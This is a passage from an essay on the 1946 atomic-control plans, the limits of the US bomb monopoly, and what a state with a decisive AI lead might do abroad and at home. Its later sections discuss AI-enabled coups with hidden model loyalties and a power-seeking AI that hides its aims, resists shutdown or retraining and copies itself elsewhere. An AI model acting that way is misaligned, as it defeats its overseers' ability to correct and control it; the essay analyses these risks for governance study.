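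In January 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, wrote that they knew of no defence guaranteed to work against the bomb. They thought the concentrated industries of the United States would make it an especially good target once other countries had the bomb, so they wanted their government to take the lead in international control before its advantage faded. But they considered reliable control "virtually impossible" in a world of fully sovereign nations, and wrote that the ultimate solution was a world state, which seemed unattainable for the time being. Their view was close to Craig's, and they reached it before any other country could threaten the United States with the bomb.

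### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The first detailed American plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), came in March 1946 from five consultants to the State Department. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who led the committee that ordered it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The report started from the fact that producing atomic power and making bombs require mostly the same steps. If countries ran their own uranium plants and merely promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to detect a switch to bomb-making in plants that looked the same either way.

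The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to understand the work as well as the people they were watching. Few good scientists would want such a dreary job, and questioning a country's officials, scientists and perhaps students would cause constant friction. Each country would also have a reason to cheat, because it would suspect the others of cheating.

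The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from national governments. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, own and run the plants that could make bomb material, and carry out its own research. Countries could still do safe work, such as research with small reactors. Inspectors would not have to determine a plant's purpose, because any uranium plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation. The plan was feasible because bombs could not be made without uranium, so inspectors would have only one material to track.

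The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. If a government seized those on its territory, the seizure would warn other governments, which could then take over the plants on their own territory. This is close to Deudney's negarchy, because the distribution of the plants would let members restrain one another, and the Authority would not need an army to rule them.

The United States would give up its monopoly in stages. The Authority would take control of raw materials first, then of the plants, and finally of research on explosives. It would receive American secrets in roughly the same order. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed for the first negotiations might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year program by as much as a year. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, many of the plants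 would still be on American soil and the United States would be ahead in any race that followed. Barnard and his co-authors thought this a reasonable exchange because they expected the monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years anyway.

### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In a speech on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against itself. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic weapons: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within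 12 months. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). According to an American government summary published by ICAAD, the plan would have required countries to destroy their atomic stocks within three months of ratification, and Moscow insisted on keeping the veto. Gromyko thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported his view that no inspection could guarantee peace and that only cooperation among nations could.

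| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority takes control of uranium | Countries agree to ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up once controls are working | The United States destroys them within three months of ratification |
| Checking | The authority inspects, and runs the dangerous plants itself | Inspection has a smaller role |
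| Punishment | A violator has no veto | The Security Council decides, and the veto remains |

### Why Moscow and Washington refused

Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop work on its own bomb while the United States still had an arsenal. It would also have had to trust an authority staffed largely by people from Western countries. Craig adds that the Americans knew about the Soviet bomb project, and Stalin knew that they knew. Accepting the plan would have exposed the Soviet Union to punishment that it could not veto.

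The timetable would have made this worse. The Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) record that in August 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, told Baruch's team that the stages would take at least five years. Stages begun in January 1947 would have ended in 1952 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so the plan would have left it without one for longer than its own programme did.

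Stalin may not have wanted any agreement on international control of atomic energy. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes from Soviet documents that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable.

Officials in Washington worried most about secret cheating. The Joint Chiefs had warned in their January paper that no inspection system could be perfect among sovereign nations, and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". If a country had made enough material for 200 bombs and inspectors found 99 per cent of it, the country could still build two. Those two would matter little if other states had hundreds, but if everyone else had disarmed, they would be the only bombs in the world. Inspection therefore has to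 become more reliable as disarmament proceeds. The Joint Chiefs still wanted every effort at negotiation to continue, because the alternative was an arms race.

American officials were not even sure they wanted to give up the bombs. In the August meeting, Admiral Turner pointed out that Baruch had promised only to dispose of them under a treaty, although the public seemed to think he had promised to destroy them. General Lemnitzer feared that if no international force had bombs, a country would gain more by secretly building one. Another participant replied that if no bombs existed, everyone would have much longer warning of an attack. John Hancock, Baruch's deputy, said the delegation did not intend to compromise on the plan's basic principles.

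Public opinion left Truman little room for concessions. In September 1945 polls, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the members of Congress questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets with other countries, according to the US Department of Energy. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the essentials of the American plan for international control at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but the plan had failed within weeks.

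Historians can reasonably doubt whether Baruch's offer was serious. Craig thinks Truman had already given up on international control and wanted Moscow to take the blame for its failure. Groves told the August meeting that if Russia rejected a plainly fair plan, the United States would have the world's support for whatever it did next. But he also wanted the Russians to have every chance to accept, and the consultants who wrote the original report seem to have believed in it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports that *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) describes the period as a rare one in which influential people seriously considered giving up such a monopoly.

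The failure fits the commitment problem, since neither side could find an order of steps that would not leave it exposed for a time. But the order may not have been decisive, because Stalin might have refused a better one.

### Burnham and Russell

The Joint Chiefs had also considered a form of hegemony in which other countries would appoint the United States trustee of all atomic weapons and promise not to build any. If a country broke that promise, American bombs and the forces of other United Nations members would destroy its plants. The Joint Chiefs doubted that the Soviet Union would agree, but they thought the idea worth exploring as a temporary measure.

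James Burnham, an American political theorist and former Trotskyist, went much further in *The Struggle for the World* (1947). He argued that civilisation could not survive if rival powers had atomic weapons, so one power had to monopolise them. He thought a world government by agreement would be preferable but would not come in time, which left a choice between a world empire led by the Soviet Union and one led by the United States. He wanted the United States to accept that role, starting with a political union with Britain and its dominions. His premise was close to Deudney's, but Deudney hopes for union. Burnham expected conquest or hegemony because he thought one state was strong enough to impose its rule and there was too little time for anything else.

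The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a world government for the same reason, and between 1945 and 1948 he repeatedly argued that the West should use the American monopoly to create one. He proposed that the United States and its allies form a federation or an atomic authority and press the Soviet Union to join, threatening war if it refused. Russell thought Stalin would probably give way. This corresponds to the unequal union in the earlier example, where B signs because it expects to lose a war.

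People still dispute whether Russell advocated preventive war. After he spoke at Westminster School in November 1948, newspapers reported that he wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and he protested that he had only described the alternatives. In the 1950s he denied ever having supported a preventive war. In a 1959 BBC interview, he accepted that he had favoured threatening one, and that anyone who makes such a threat must be prepared to carry it out. His defenders stress that he wanted the threat to produce an agreement. His critics point to a private letter of May 1948, in which he expected the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe and still thought the war would be worth fighting. Both accounts can be true, because Russell proposed an ultimatum and was willing to accept the war that might follow.

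### Why the monopoly did not become rule

The Soviet Union could not retaliate with atomic bombs before August 1949, yet the United States neither attacked it nor dictated terms. This suggests that something other than the threat of atomic retaliation restrained the United States. The American monopoly also did not stop Stalin from cutting off the roads and railways to West Berlin in June 1948.

Part of the explanation is that the monopoly was much weaker than it looked. The American government kept the size of its early stockpile secret even from many senior officials, and later declassified it.

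| Year | Bombs in the American stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

When Burnham's book came out, the United States had about a dozen atomic bombs to back the empire he proposed. Crews had to assemble each bomb by hand, and in mid-1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them. Most of the bombers would have needed bases in other countries to reach their targets. The air force had poor maps of the Soviet interior and relied partly on captured German photographs.

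In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, but they did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe. Stalin could thus retaliate without an atomic bomb, by occupying the countries the United States most wanted to protect. American forces were too small to stop him on the ground, since the country had reduced them from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million by 1947. The monopoly therefore served mainly to offset Soviet strength on land.

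Moral and domestic restraint also mattered. The Joint Chiefs envisaged using the bomb only against an aggressor, and Barnard and colleagues thought the American reluctance to start wars would be a disadvantage in an atomic conflict. But this restraint was not entirely spontaneous or secure. In the August 1946 meeting, Hancock worried that Americans might come to condemn the bomb, and Groves suggested working privately to prevent such a movement.

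American officials expected the atomic monopoly to last longer than it did. In early 1946 the Joint Chiefs thought another great power would need five to seven years to build a bomb with foreign help and fifteen to twenty without it. As late as July 1949, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. In Fearon's model, a state whose advantage is about to disappear is tempted to attack, but the American government did not know how soon its own advantage would disappear.

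The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris a few days later, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The monopoly was over, but the United States still had about 170 bombs and the Soviet Union had hardly any. In 1950 Truman's advisers considered a preventive war and rejected it, partly because many Americans would have found a surprise attack repugnant. Their decision is better evidence of restraint than the fact that the United States did not attack in 1946, when it could hardly have done so.

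The episode disproves the claim that a state will always try to rule the world if it alone has a revolutionary weapon. It can't show which of the restraints mattered most, because they all operated at once. It also concerns one democracy at the end of an exhausting war. If Hitler or Stalin had held the same monopoly, the weakness of the early arsenal would have restrained him too, but American public opinion would not.

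### A shorter lead in a faster technology

The American monopoly lasted 49 months, about seven times the average lead of American AI models over Chinese ones. A lead is useful for coercion only if its holder can turn it into military power before it ends. The United States needed almost the whole four years to build a substantial arsenal, so it lost the monopoly just as the bomb was becoming a decisive weapon. If it took as long to build a missile shield or a new kind of army with AI, a lead of a few months would probably be useless for coercion.

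AI might be quicker to use than the atomic bomb was. The American stockpile grew from 13 bombs to 170 in two years, doubling about every six and a half months, and each bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium. A developer can copy a finished model in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow. The delay that protected the Soviet Union could therefore be far shorter in cyber operations, which need no factories.

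Rivals would also find it harder to tell who was ahead in AI. The whole world learned of the bomb from Hiroshima, and a test anywhere left debris in the air, but a model that its developer keeps in-house leaves no comparable trace. However, the size of the American arsenal stayed secret for years, and Burnham and Russell based their proposals on a force that barely existed. People could similarly overestimate the military power of AI if they judged it by impressive demonstrations.

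Spies shortened the American lead, although the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. Its first bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, which Klaus Fuchs and others had passed to Moscow. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord infers from this espionage that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even under wartime security. A thief with enough chips could close the gap faster with a stolen AI model than the Soviet Union did with stolen blueprints. Chips are the nearest equivalent of uranium, but they have so many ordinary uses that an authority trying to own them all would be taking over much of the modern economy.

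The atomic bomb also differed from AI in that the US government controlled it, so Truman could offer the bombs, plants and secrets to an international authority. In August 1945 he had ordered officials to release nothing about the bomb without his approval, and a 1946 law gave the government ownership of all bomb material in the country. In 2026, private companies own the leading AI models and sell access to them abroad. A president who wanted to use those models to coerce other countries, or to place them under international control, would first have to get the companies' cooperation or seize the models.

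## What a dominant state could do abroad and at home

Suppose a government has secured the best AI models and used them to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It can destroy its rivals' forces, and they can no longer retaliate. It still has to decide what it wants from its rivals, and its choices range from letting the lead lapse to annexing the rest of the world.

| Choice | What the leader has to police | What the others keep |
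|---|---|---|
| Let the lead lapse | Nothing abroad | Everything, including the chance to catch up |
| Forbid rival AI projects | Chips, data centres and AI research | Their governments, laws and weapons |
| Disarm others under inspection | AI, and also weapons, arms factories and laboratories | Their governments, laws and police |
| Rule through clients | Who governs, and whether they obey | A flag, local officials and some of their laws |
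| Annex | The daily obedience of the population | Whatever the leader's own law allows them |

The leading state could forbid rival AI projects, disarm other states or rule them through clients. These are all forms of hegemony because the other states remain formally independent, while annexing them would be conquest.

A ban on rival AI projects would require more intrusive inspections as algorithms improved, though it looks like the lightest form of control at first, when the leading state only has to watch advanced chips and the largest data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Suppose that a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips when the ban begins. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, the same model would need about 400 chips after five years. Progress would probably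 be slower under a ban, but inspectors would still have to search smaller and smaller sites, and might end up watching ordinary offices.

The ban would also leave the other states exposed to one another. India and Pakistan would keep nuclear weapons that were useless against the leader but could still destroy each other's cities. By Deudney's standard they would need a common government, and a leader that cared only about its own safety would have no reason to provide one. Disarmament under inspection is the least intrusive way to remove the nuclear danger between them, but it would leave both defenceless against the leader.

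A dominant state with limited aims may also end up conquering its rivals if it cannot be sure they have disarmed. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. He reports that the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition left Saddam Hussein in power, and the United Nations required him to disarm under inspection. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, who left in 1998. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely on the claim that Iraq still had forbidden weapons, but found no stockpiles. It governed the country directly for more than a year.

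A dominant state that rules through client states avoids the work of administering them, but it has to keep them obedient. The Soviet Union let Hungary and Czechoslovakia have their own governments after the Second World War, but sent its army into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when it feared losing control of them.

A state that annexes others has to decide whether their people can vote. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. If the United States annexed every other country and gave everyone an equal vote, Americans would be a small minority and the enlarged state would resemble a union. If it withheld the vote from the people it annexed, it would have more than 20 subjects for every citizen.

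### The singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. It can also control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A singleton can contain many groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does.

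The definition concerns what the agency can do, whether or not it does it. A leader that had only banned rival AI projects might already be a singleton if it could take over any country's taxes and borders at will, even though every other government still looked independent. Deudney's union would be a singleton if its members could together stop any one of them from rearming. If a strong member could leave and rearm, the union would be closer to an alliance.

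Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Political units have grown from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international organisations. He also suggests that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve some problems, such as dangerous arms races. He shares Deudney's worry that nobody could escape a bad world government, and adds that such a government would have no other states to learn from or fall behind.

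A union might keep some of the protection that neighbours provide. Bostrom notes that a good singleton could preserve different societies within itself, and people could then compare them and perhaps move between them. An emperor could permit the same variety but could also withdraw it. The term "singleton" therefore covers both union and empire, which Deudney considers opposites, so a forecast that a singleton will form does not specify which of the two to expect.

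### Aiming for a lead and aiming to rule

Few people who want their country to lead in AI say they want it to rule the world. Aschenbrenner is unusually explicit about what he would do with a lead. He wants an alliance of democracies to get perhaps two years ahead, so that it has time to slow down at critical moments and test dangerous systems. In another chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that the American government will take charge, the leading laboratories will merge and the democracies will form a coalition. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and guarantee not to interfere in their affairs, and in return they would accept limits on AI and safety rules.

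Aschenbrenner rejects an early treaty between equals because he thinks it would be too easy to break. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating made no difference. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state could win outright by secretly starting a crash programme.

His plan amounts to banning rival AI projects and promising to leave everything else alone. But enforcing the ban would mean interfering, since inspectors would have to enter Chinese data centres. The promise also faces the commitment problem, because by then China would have no way to hold the United States to it.

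Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear non-proliferation system as a precedent. Under it, countries that renounced the bomb got help with peaceful nuclear technology. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the system's 1968 treaty together, when each could destroy the other. India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired the bomb anyway, and the United States did not conquer them for it. The precedent therefore supports a bargain among near-equals at least as well as it supports terms set by a victor.

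Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's assumptions that China would not attack first and that Washington could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. They also doubt that Washington would prioritize a safety regime. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his account of a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Politics has not followed his forecast. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that by May 2026 the laboratories had not merged, the democracies had formed no coordinated coalition and the United States had loosened its export controls.

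Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar coalition in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It would secure its own chip supply, deny chips to adversaries and gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries preferred accepting those terms to competing. Amodei also hoped the coalition would promote democracy, which goes further than Aschenbrenner's offer to leave other governments alone.

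In his 2026 essays, he pays more attention to what democracies might do to themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he still wants to use AI to weaken autocracies from within. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he mainly demands that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder reports that he finds autonomous weapons a harder case because he worries about too few people having their "fingers on the button".

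American policy is less clear about what the lead is for. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its measures mostly aim to speed up innovation, build more data centres, export American AI to allies and enforce chip controls more tightly. None of them would put the United States in charge of another country. The government also hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has allowed exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

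Chinese official documents also express a wish to lead in AI while denying any wish to dominate other states. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A 2019 defence white paper declared that China would never seek hegemony or spheres of influence. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative said that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries from doing so. In July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

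Rendall and his co-authors conclude that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the claim that China is racing for lasting dominance almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. But the Chinese statements are weak evidence of what Beijing would do with a decisive advantage, because a country that is behind benefits from a rule against excluding others, and a government that planned to dominate would have good reason not to announce it. The American plan does not mention ruling anyone, but that is also weak evidence of what the United States would do.

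A country can gain a lead just by working faster than others, but to keep it permanently, it has to control what they build so that they can't catch up. "Unchallenged" dominance, taken literally, would therefore require at least a ban on rival projects. A government that wanted extra time only to make its own AI safe could let the lead lapse afterwards. Aschenbrenner wants to use part of the lead for safety and the rest to impose lasting rules, so his plan to get ahead ends in a limited form of hegemony.

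### A leader that gives its partners a voice

Hegemony can also include some of the mutual restraint that Deudney hopes for. *The nature and sources of liberal international order* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 1999) tries to explain why Western Europe and Japan accepted American leadership after 1945 instead of forming alliances against it. Its explanation starts with co-binding, in which states lock one another into institutions that constrain them all. NATO's members not only promised to defend each other but also planned their forces jointly, set up an international command and made it hard to leave. The alliance was meant to restrain Germany and tie the United States to Europe as well as to keep the Soviet Union out. The European Coal and Steel Community pooled industries that its members would have needed for a war against one another.

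The other part of their answer is what they call penetrated hegemony. Power in the United States is divided among many offices, which make many of their decisions in the open. A foreign government that dislikes an American policy can lobby Congress, the agencies and the press, and it usually gets some warning of what is coming. Deudney and Ikenberry think this access made American leadership more legitimate and gave the allies less reason to resist it. The arrangement was still unequal, since Germany and Japan accepted limits on their sovereignty that the United States did not.

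But the United States needed its partners at the time. It wanted bases, soldiers and markets, and it faced a Soviet army it could not easily match in Europe. Realists therefore expected the Western institutions to weaken once the Soviet threat was gone. Deudney and Ikenberry disagreed, because the institutions partly predated the Cold War and had purposes beyond it. NATO has since doubled from 16 members to 32, which supports their view.

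But it has not bound the United States tightly. France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the United States invaded anyway. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, refused to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. The United States still had reasons to keep its allies throughout these years, so we cannot tell from NATO's survival how a state that needed no allies would behave.

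A decisive advantage in AI would remove several of those reasons. If robots and AI did the fighting and manufacturing, the leader would no longer need allied soldiers or workers, and it might in time replace foreign suppliers of chipmaking machines. Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a victorious state accepts restraints partly to preserve a favourable order for when it is weaker. A leader that expected never to weaken would not have that motive.

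Allies' access to decision-makers could also shrink. Penetrated hegemony works because many people take part in American decisions and outsiders can find out who they are. If a few officials made the important decisions in secret with the help of AI, allies would have much less chance to influence them. Self-binding would therefore be most credible if it began while the leader still needed its partners and gave them something they could withhold, such as control over some of its chips. Without that leverage, their safety would depend on whether voters, courts and officials in the leading state could still restrain its government.

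### What rule abroad does to the victor

Republican writers have long warned that a people who rule others may lose their own freedom. Their main example is Rome. In his *Considerations on the Causes of the Greatness of the Romans* (1734), Montesquieu explained that the republic was safe while its armies fought in Italy and its soldiers remained citizens. Once the legions spent years overseas, the soldiers came to depend on their generals and cared less about the city. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) he added that a democracy that governs a conquered nation as subjects endangers its own liberty, because it has to give too much power to the officials it sends there.

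When Sulla led his army against Rome in 88 BC, all but one of his senior officers deserted him, according to the historian Appian. The soldiers marched anyway and took the city. Caesar also led his army against Rome, in 49 BC, after it had spent years conquering Gaul with him.

The warning does not always hold. Britain extended the vote at home while it ruled a vast empire, although it kept much of its military power at sea or overseas. France came closer to the Roman pattern in May 1958, when army officers in Algeria rebelled, took Corsica and threatened to land troops near Paris. The government fell and Charles de Gaulle returned to power, but France remained a democracy. Empire seems most dangerous to liberty when the forces that control its subjects are loyal to a commander and could be used at home.

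Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, and even Sulla needed thousands of followers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this need by replacing these people. A head of state might commission military AI that obeyed him personally. Developers might build a hidden loyalty into a model and pass it on to later models. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use their unmatched abilities to plan a seizure of power.

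Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, expects that most soldiers would refuse a direct order to fire on civilians, and that a commander with fully automated forces would face no such refusal. The record of human soldiers is more mixed. Chinese troops fired on civilians in Beijing in 1989, but two years later a KGB unit's refusal to storm the Russian parliament helped defeat the coup in Moscow. Even unreliable refusal can protect people, because a plotter who can't be sure of his troops may never act.

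Machines could also refuse orders, if their makers designed them to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to follow the law and not assist coups, check models for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several institutions. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to be subject to courts and legislation as well as to senior officers. An AI trained this way might be harder to intimidate than a conscript. But anyone able to retrain it could remove this protection, and a president with emergency powers might be able to do so.

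This gives Montesquieu's warning a new form. A government that ruled the world with human garrisons would need millions of soldiers, many of whom might object. With AI, it could use automated inspectors, surveillance and robotic police instead, and it could also use them on its own citizens. Enforcing a ban on rival AI projects would require fewer of these tools than annexing other states, so the danger to its citizens grows with the amount of control it seeks abroad.

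The few people who control a superintelligence could stage a coup at home even if their state did not rule abroad, a danger the Manhattan Trap already includes. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat "human takeover" by such people as a separate danger from takeover by AI. *The Enlightened Absolutists* includes the owner of a leading company among the possible dictators. Putting AI under government control would remove that owner as a candidate but strengthen candidates within government.

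The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) takes this as a reason to keep AI decentralised. It argues that the United States can beat China in frontier AI but not at centralisation, which an authoritarian system does better and with no political downside. The argument is weaker if a decisive advantage depends on putting most of the chips and talent into one project. A democracy would then have to choose between its best chance of winning and the divided control that protects its citizens.

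### If nobody controls the AI

The discussion so far assumes that the victor's AI obeys someone. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh consider a system that is harder to control in *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), which links the control of superintelligence to republican constitutionalism. Rendall and colleagues quote them as saying that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Republics restrain officials by giving other people enough power to stop them, but it is doubtful that any group of people could stop such a system.

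An AI that reliably refused to help a president seize power would also have to resist being retrained to obey him. But if its makers had given it a harmful goal by mistake, the same resistance would stop them from correcting it. An AI that accepted every correction would be safer in this respect but much more useful to a usurper. Requiring several independent institutions to approve any change might help, if they stayed independent and the AI accepted their decisions.

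In a 2023 survey that Rendall and his co-authors cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such a system could harm people without hating them, by using resources they need. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since being switched off would stop it from achieving almost any goal. It might hide its aims until resistance was useless, copy itself to other computers or offer its help to a foreign government that was losing the AI race.

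*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* gives a less bleak forecast. It uses an economic model to suggest that an AI with no rivals would govern as a "rational autocrat", because it would gain from keeping people productive. That reasoning holds only while people produce something the AI wants. If robots could do all the work more cheaply, the AI would have little economic reason to keep people alive or comfortable. In the same model, competition restrains rival AIs if people can flee from one to another.

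A state that banned every rival project would remove that competition. If it also ruled other countries through automated inspectors and weapons, it would have built the machinery of a world government and let the AI operate it. Rendall and colleagues write that an AI beyond human control "might itself become the hierarch". It would not need to conquer other countries, because the winning state would already have conquered them.

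## How states join by agreement, and what an agreement on AI would need

If states united before any of them had a decisive advantage, each could insist on keeping some control over the common government. Sovereign states have seldom given up power in this way. Deudney's main example, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), is the United States between 1787 and 1861. He argues that the early union was neither a state, because its central government had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor a system of separate states, because its members had too little independence. In *Binding sovereigns* (1996) he contrasts it with the European, or Westphalian, system, which has hierarchy inside each state and anarchy between them.

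### The American union, 1787–1861

The thirteen states had reason to fear both foreign powers and one another. Settlers from Connecticut and Pennsylvania had fought over the Wyoming Valley, and influential people in Vermont were discussing a British protectorate. When indebted farmers rebelled in western Massachusetts, the state's militia refused to suppress them. According to Deudney, this increased support for a stronger union.

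The Constitution gave the union control of war, treaties, foreign trade and coinage, and let Congress raise taxes. States could no longer make treaties, and they needed Congress's consent to keep troops or warships in peacetime. They kept most of the ordinary work of government, as well as their militias. Congress could call out the militias to enforce the law or repel an invasion, but the states trained them and appointed their officers. Congress could raise an army, but could not fund it for more than two years at a time.

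James Madison calculated in *The Federalist* that the country could support a standing army of at most 30,000 men, who would face state militias of nearly half a million armed citizens if a president tried to use the army against the states. The governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut used their control of these militias in 1812, when they refused to put them under federal command for the war with Britain.

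Virginia had about twelve times as many people as Delaware. The states compromised by dividing seats in the House of Representatives by population and giving each state two senators. Madison described the equal vote in the Senate as a way to preserve the sovereignty the states retained. State legislatures chose the senators, and some tried to instruct them how to vote. Deudney notes that these attempts failed, and that political parties spanning many states further weakened the Senate's role as an assembly of states.

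The more dangerous division was between states that allowed slavery and states that did not. For decades Congress kept the two groups equal in the Senate by admitting new states in pairs, such as Missouri and Maine, and by 1848 there were fifteen of each. California then joined as a free state in 1850, followed by Minnesota in 1858 and Oregon in 1859. Free states now outnumbered slave states 18 to 15, and the South seemed unable to regain equality without expanding into the Caribbean. Southern states began to secede after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, and the war that followed killed at least 600,000 soldiers. Deudney dates the end of the Philadelphian system to this war. He cites the historian James McPherson, who observed that Americans generally used "the United States" as a plural before the war and as a singular after it.

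The union had kept its members from fighting one another for more than seventy years, but its balance depended on how fast each side grew. Fearon's rising state creates the same problem, and AI could shift the balance between members far faster than westward settlement did. The states' control of armed men protected them from the central government, but it also helped the South to fight. In a world union whose members kept usable nuclear weapons, a war of secession could be a nuclear war. Deudney proposes putting part of the launch codes under common control to keep the protection without that danger.

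The union restrained the use of power only among its members, not against the Native American nations whose land it took. No one had asked the people held in slavery whether they consented.

### Force and agreement in Switzerland, Germany and Italy

Switzerland became a federation after a civil war. In November 1847 the majority of cantons defeated a league of seven Catholic cantons in less than a month, with about a hundred deaths. The constitution of 1848 was generous to the losers. Each full canton got two seats in the upper house, whatever its size, and the federal government could not keep a standing army, though no canton could keep more than 300 permanent troops without federal permission. Even so, five of the seven defeated cantons voted against the constitution and had to join because most of the other cantons had approved it.

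Prussia united Germany mainly by war. It annexed Hanover and several smaller states in 1866. But the southern states joined by treaty in 1870, during a war with France, and Bismarck secretly paid the king of Bavaria to support the new empire. Prussia's king was always emperor, and Prussia had about 60 per cent of the population, but it had only 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council. Fourteen votes could block a change to the constitution, so Prussia could block one alone, and Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg could do so together, with 14 votes between them.

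In Italy, the kingdom of Piedmont absorbed the other states and governed them through its own laws and prefects. Voters approved each annexation in a plebiscite, by more than 99 per cent in Naples, but Garibaldi's army had already conquered the south. In *Structuring the State* (2006), Daniel Ziblatt examines why Prussia left its partners more self-government than Piedmont did, although Prussia was much more dominant. He finds that most of the smaller German states had working parliaments, tax offices and officials, so Prussia could bargain with them and leave them to govern. The governments of southern Italy collapsed, so Piedmont had nobody there to leave in charge.

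If Ziblatt is right, weaker states keep more autonomy when a stronger one finds them useful as administrators. AI could remove that protection by letting the stronger state run distant tax offices and police forces itself. Germany's unification combined conquest, bribery and a real constitution, which shows why it is hard to sort historical cases into consent and force.

### Why states have united

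The political scientist William Riker gave the best-known explanation in *Federalism* (1964). He treated a federation as a bargain with two conditions. The politicians who offer it want to control more territory but are unable or unwilling to take it by force. Those who accept it need protection from a military or diplomatic threat, or hope to share in the union's conquests. He thought both were necessary and found them in every federation he examined.

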